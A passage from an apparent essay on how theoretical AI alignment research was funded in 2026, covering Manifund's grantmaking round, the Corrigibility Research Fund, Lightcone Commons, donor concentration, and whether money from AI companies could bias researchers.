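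A funding round run by grantmaking.ai, a platform hosted by Manifund, shows how many good small projects still lacked money in 2026. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a plan to decide within weeks on grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a range the organisers thought large funders could not serve. Manifund reports that the round received 581 applications and that reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million available paid for only 33. If all 33 were among the 91, another 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them too would have cost less than $1.8 million, or about 0.1% of what funders expected to spend that year.

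Two newer funds support theorists more directly. ILIAD funds foundational alignment research and accepts individuals from outside the usual academic routes, but it does not publish the size of its grants. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on designing AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, a central problem in agent foundations. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each, which covers about two months of research at a typical stipend of $100,000 a year.

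Lightcone Commons could matter more than either of them. Oliver Habryka announced it in July 2026. Its process is similar to SFF's but designed to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time, and it has "direct grantors" who can make immediate grants on their own judgement. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, so there should be someone who can assess a proposal in agent foundations. The first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, nine times Lightspeed's target in 2023. By 1 November it had not published a list of grantees, so theory's share is still unknown.

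### Whose money is it?

The field still depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in Manifund's estimates for 2025 and was due to supply about 54% in 2026. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round, and Tallinn provided the rest. A theorist who applies to Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons is therefore often asking the same two donors for money, as in 2022.

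There are more alternative funders now than when the Future Fund collapsed. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. The Astralis Foundation, which planned to move about $100 million in 2026, pools money from well over a dozen donors, but it concentrates on Europe and Asia and accepts no unsolicited requests. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had once aimed to direct $200 million in 2026. Most of this money goes to organisations, and little of it is available to mathematicians without an employer.

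AI companies and people who own shares in them are the other growing source of funding. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million to AI safety and related work in 2026. AI safety researchers have no way to apply to the foundation, and its stated priorities are protection against biological and cyber threats, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people.

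OpenAI has explained why it funds theoretical research outside the company. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues that its own staff are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many kinds of conceptual work. It also says that today's methods may not scale as it expects. In that case the field would need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work", meaning ideas that do not all fail for the same reason.

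This is a good argument for funding theorists, but it would be just as good if the money came from someone else. Researchers who depend on an AI company may avoid conclusions that would hurt it, such as a proof that its main method of supervision cannot work for more capable systems. This could happen even if the company never interfered, because people choose their next project with the next grant in mind.

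OpenAI says its gift did not influence how the Alignment Project chose its grantees. The gift paid for additional projects that had already passed AISI's review, which left little room for influence in the first round. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, and other companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, also contributed. Having a government institute choose the projects is a real safeguard against funders' influence, but a weaker one if the institute needs the same companies to pay for a second round.

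Companies have tended to fund more practical subjects when they choose the subjects themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund that issued calls for proposals in biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, none of which is alignment theory. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects under those calls.

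Some funders have tried to stay financially independent of AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies but by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it gains nothing if the policies it supports make those companies more valuable.

Manifund says many people in the field expect large donations from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it wants to use some of this money for regranting. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgement about research, but could not easily sell their shares. Now that more of them can, Manifund plans to ask them to fund part of their own regranting budgets. This could restore something close to the Future Fund's programme, with people who know the field making quick grants to individuals.

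It would also tie those grants to the value of a few young companies, as in 2022. A fall in AI share prices could reduce many donors' giving at once, just when their grantees needed new stipends. The legal risk should be smaller, because the donors would be giving away their own shares rather than money that a failing company owed to its customers.
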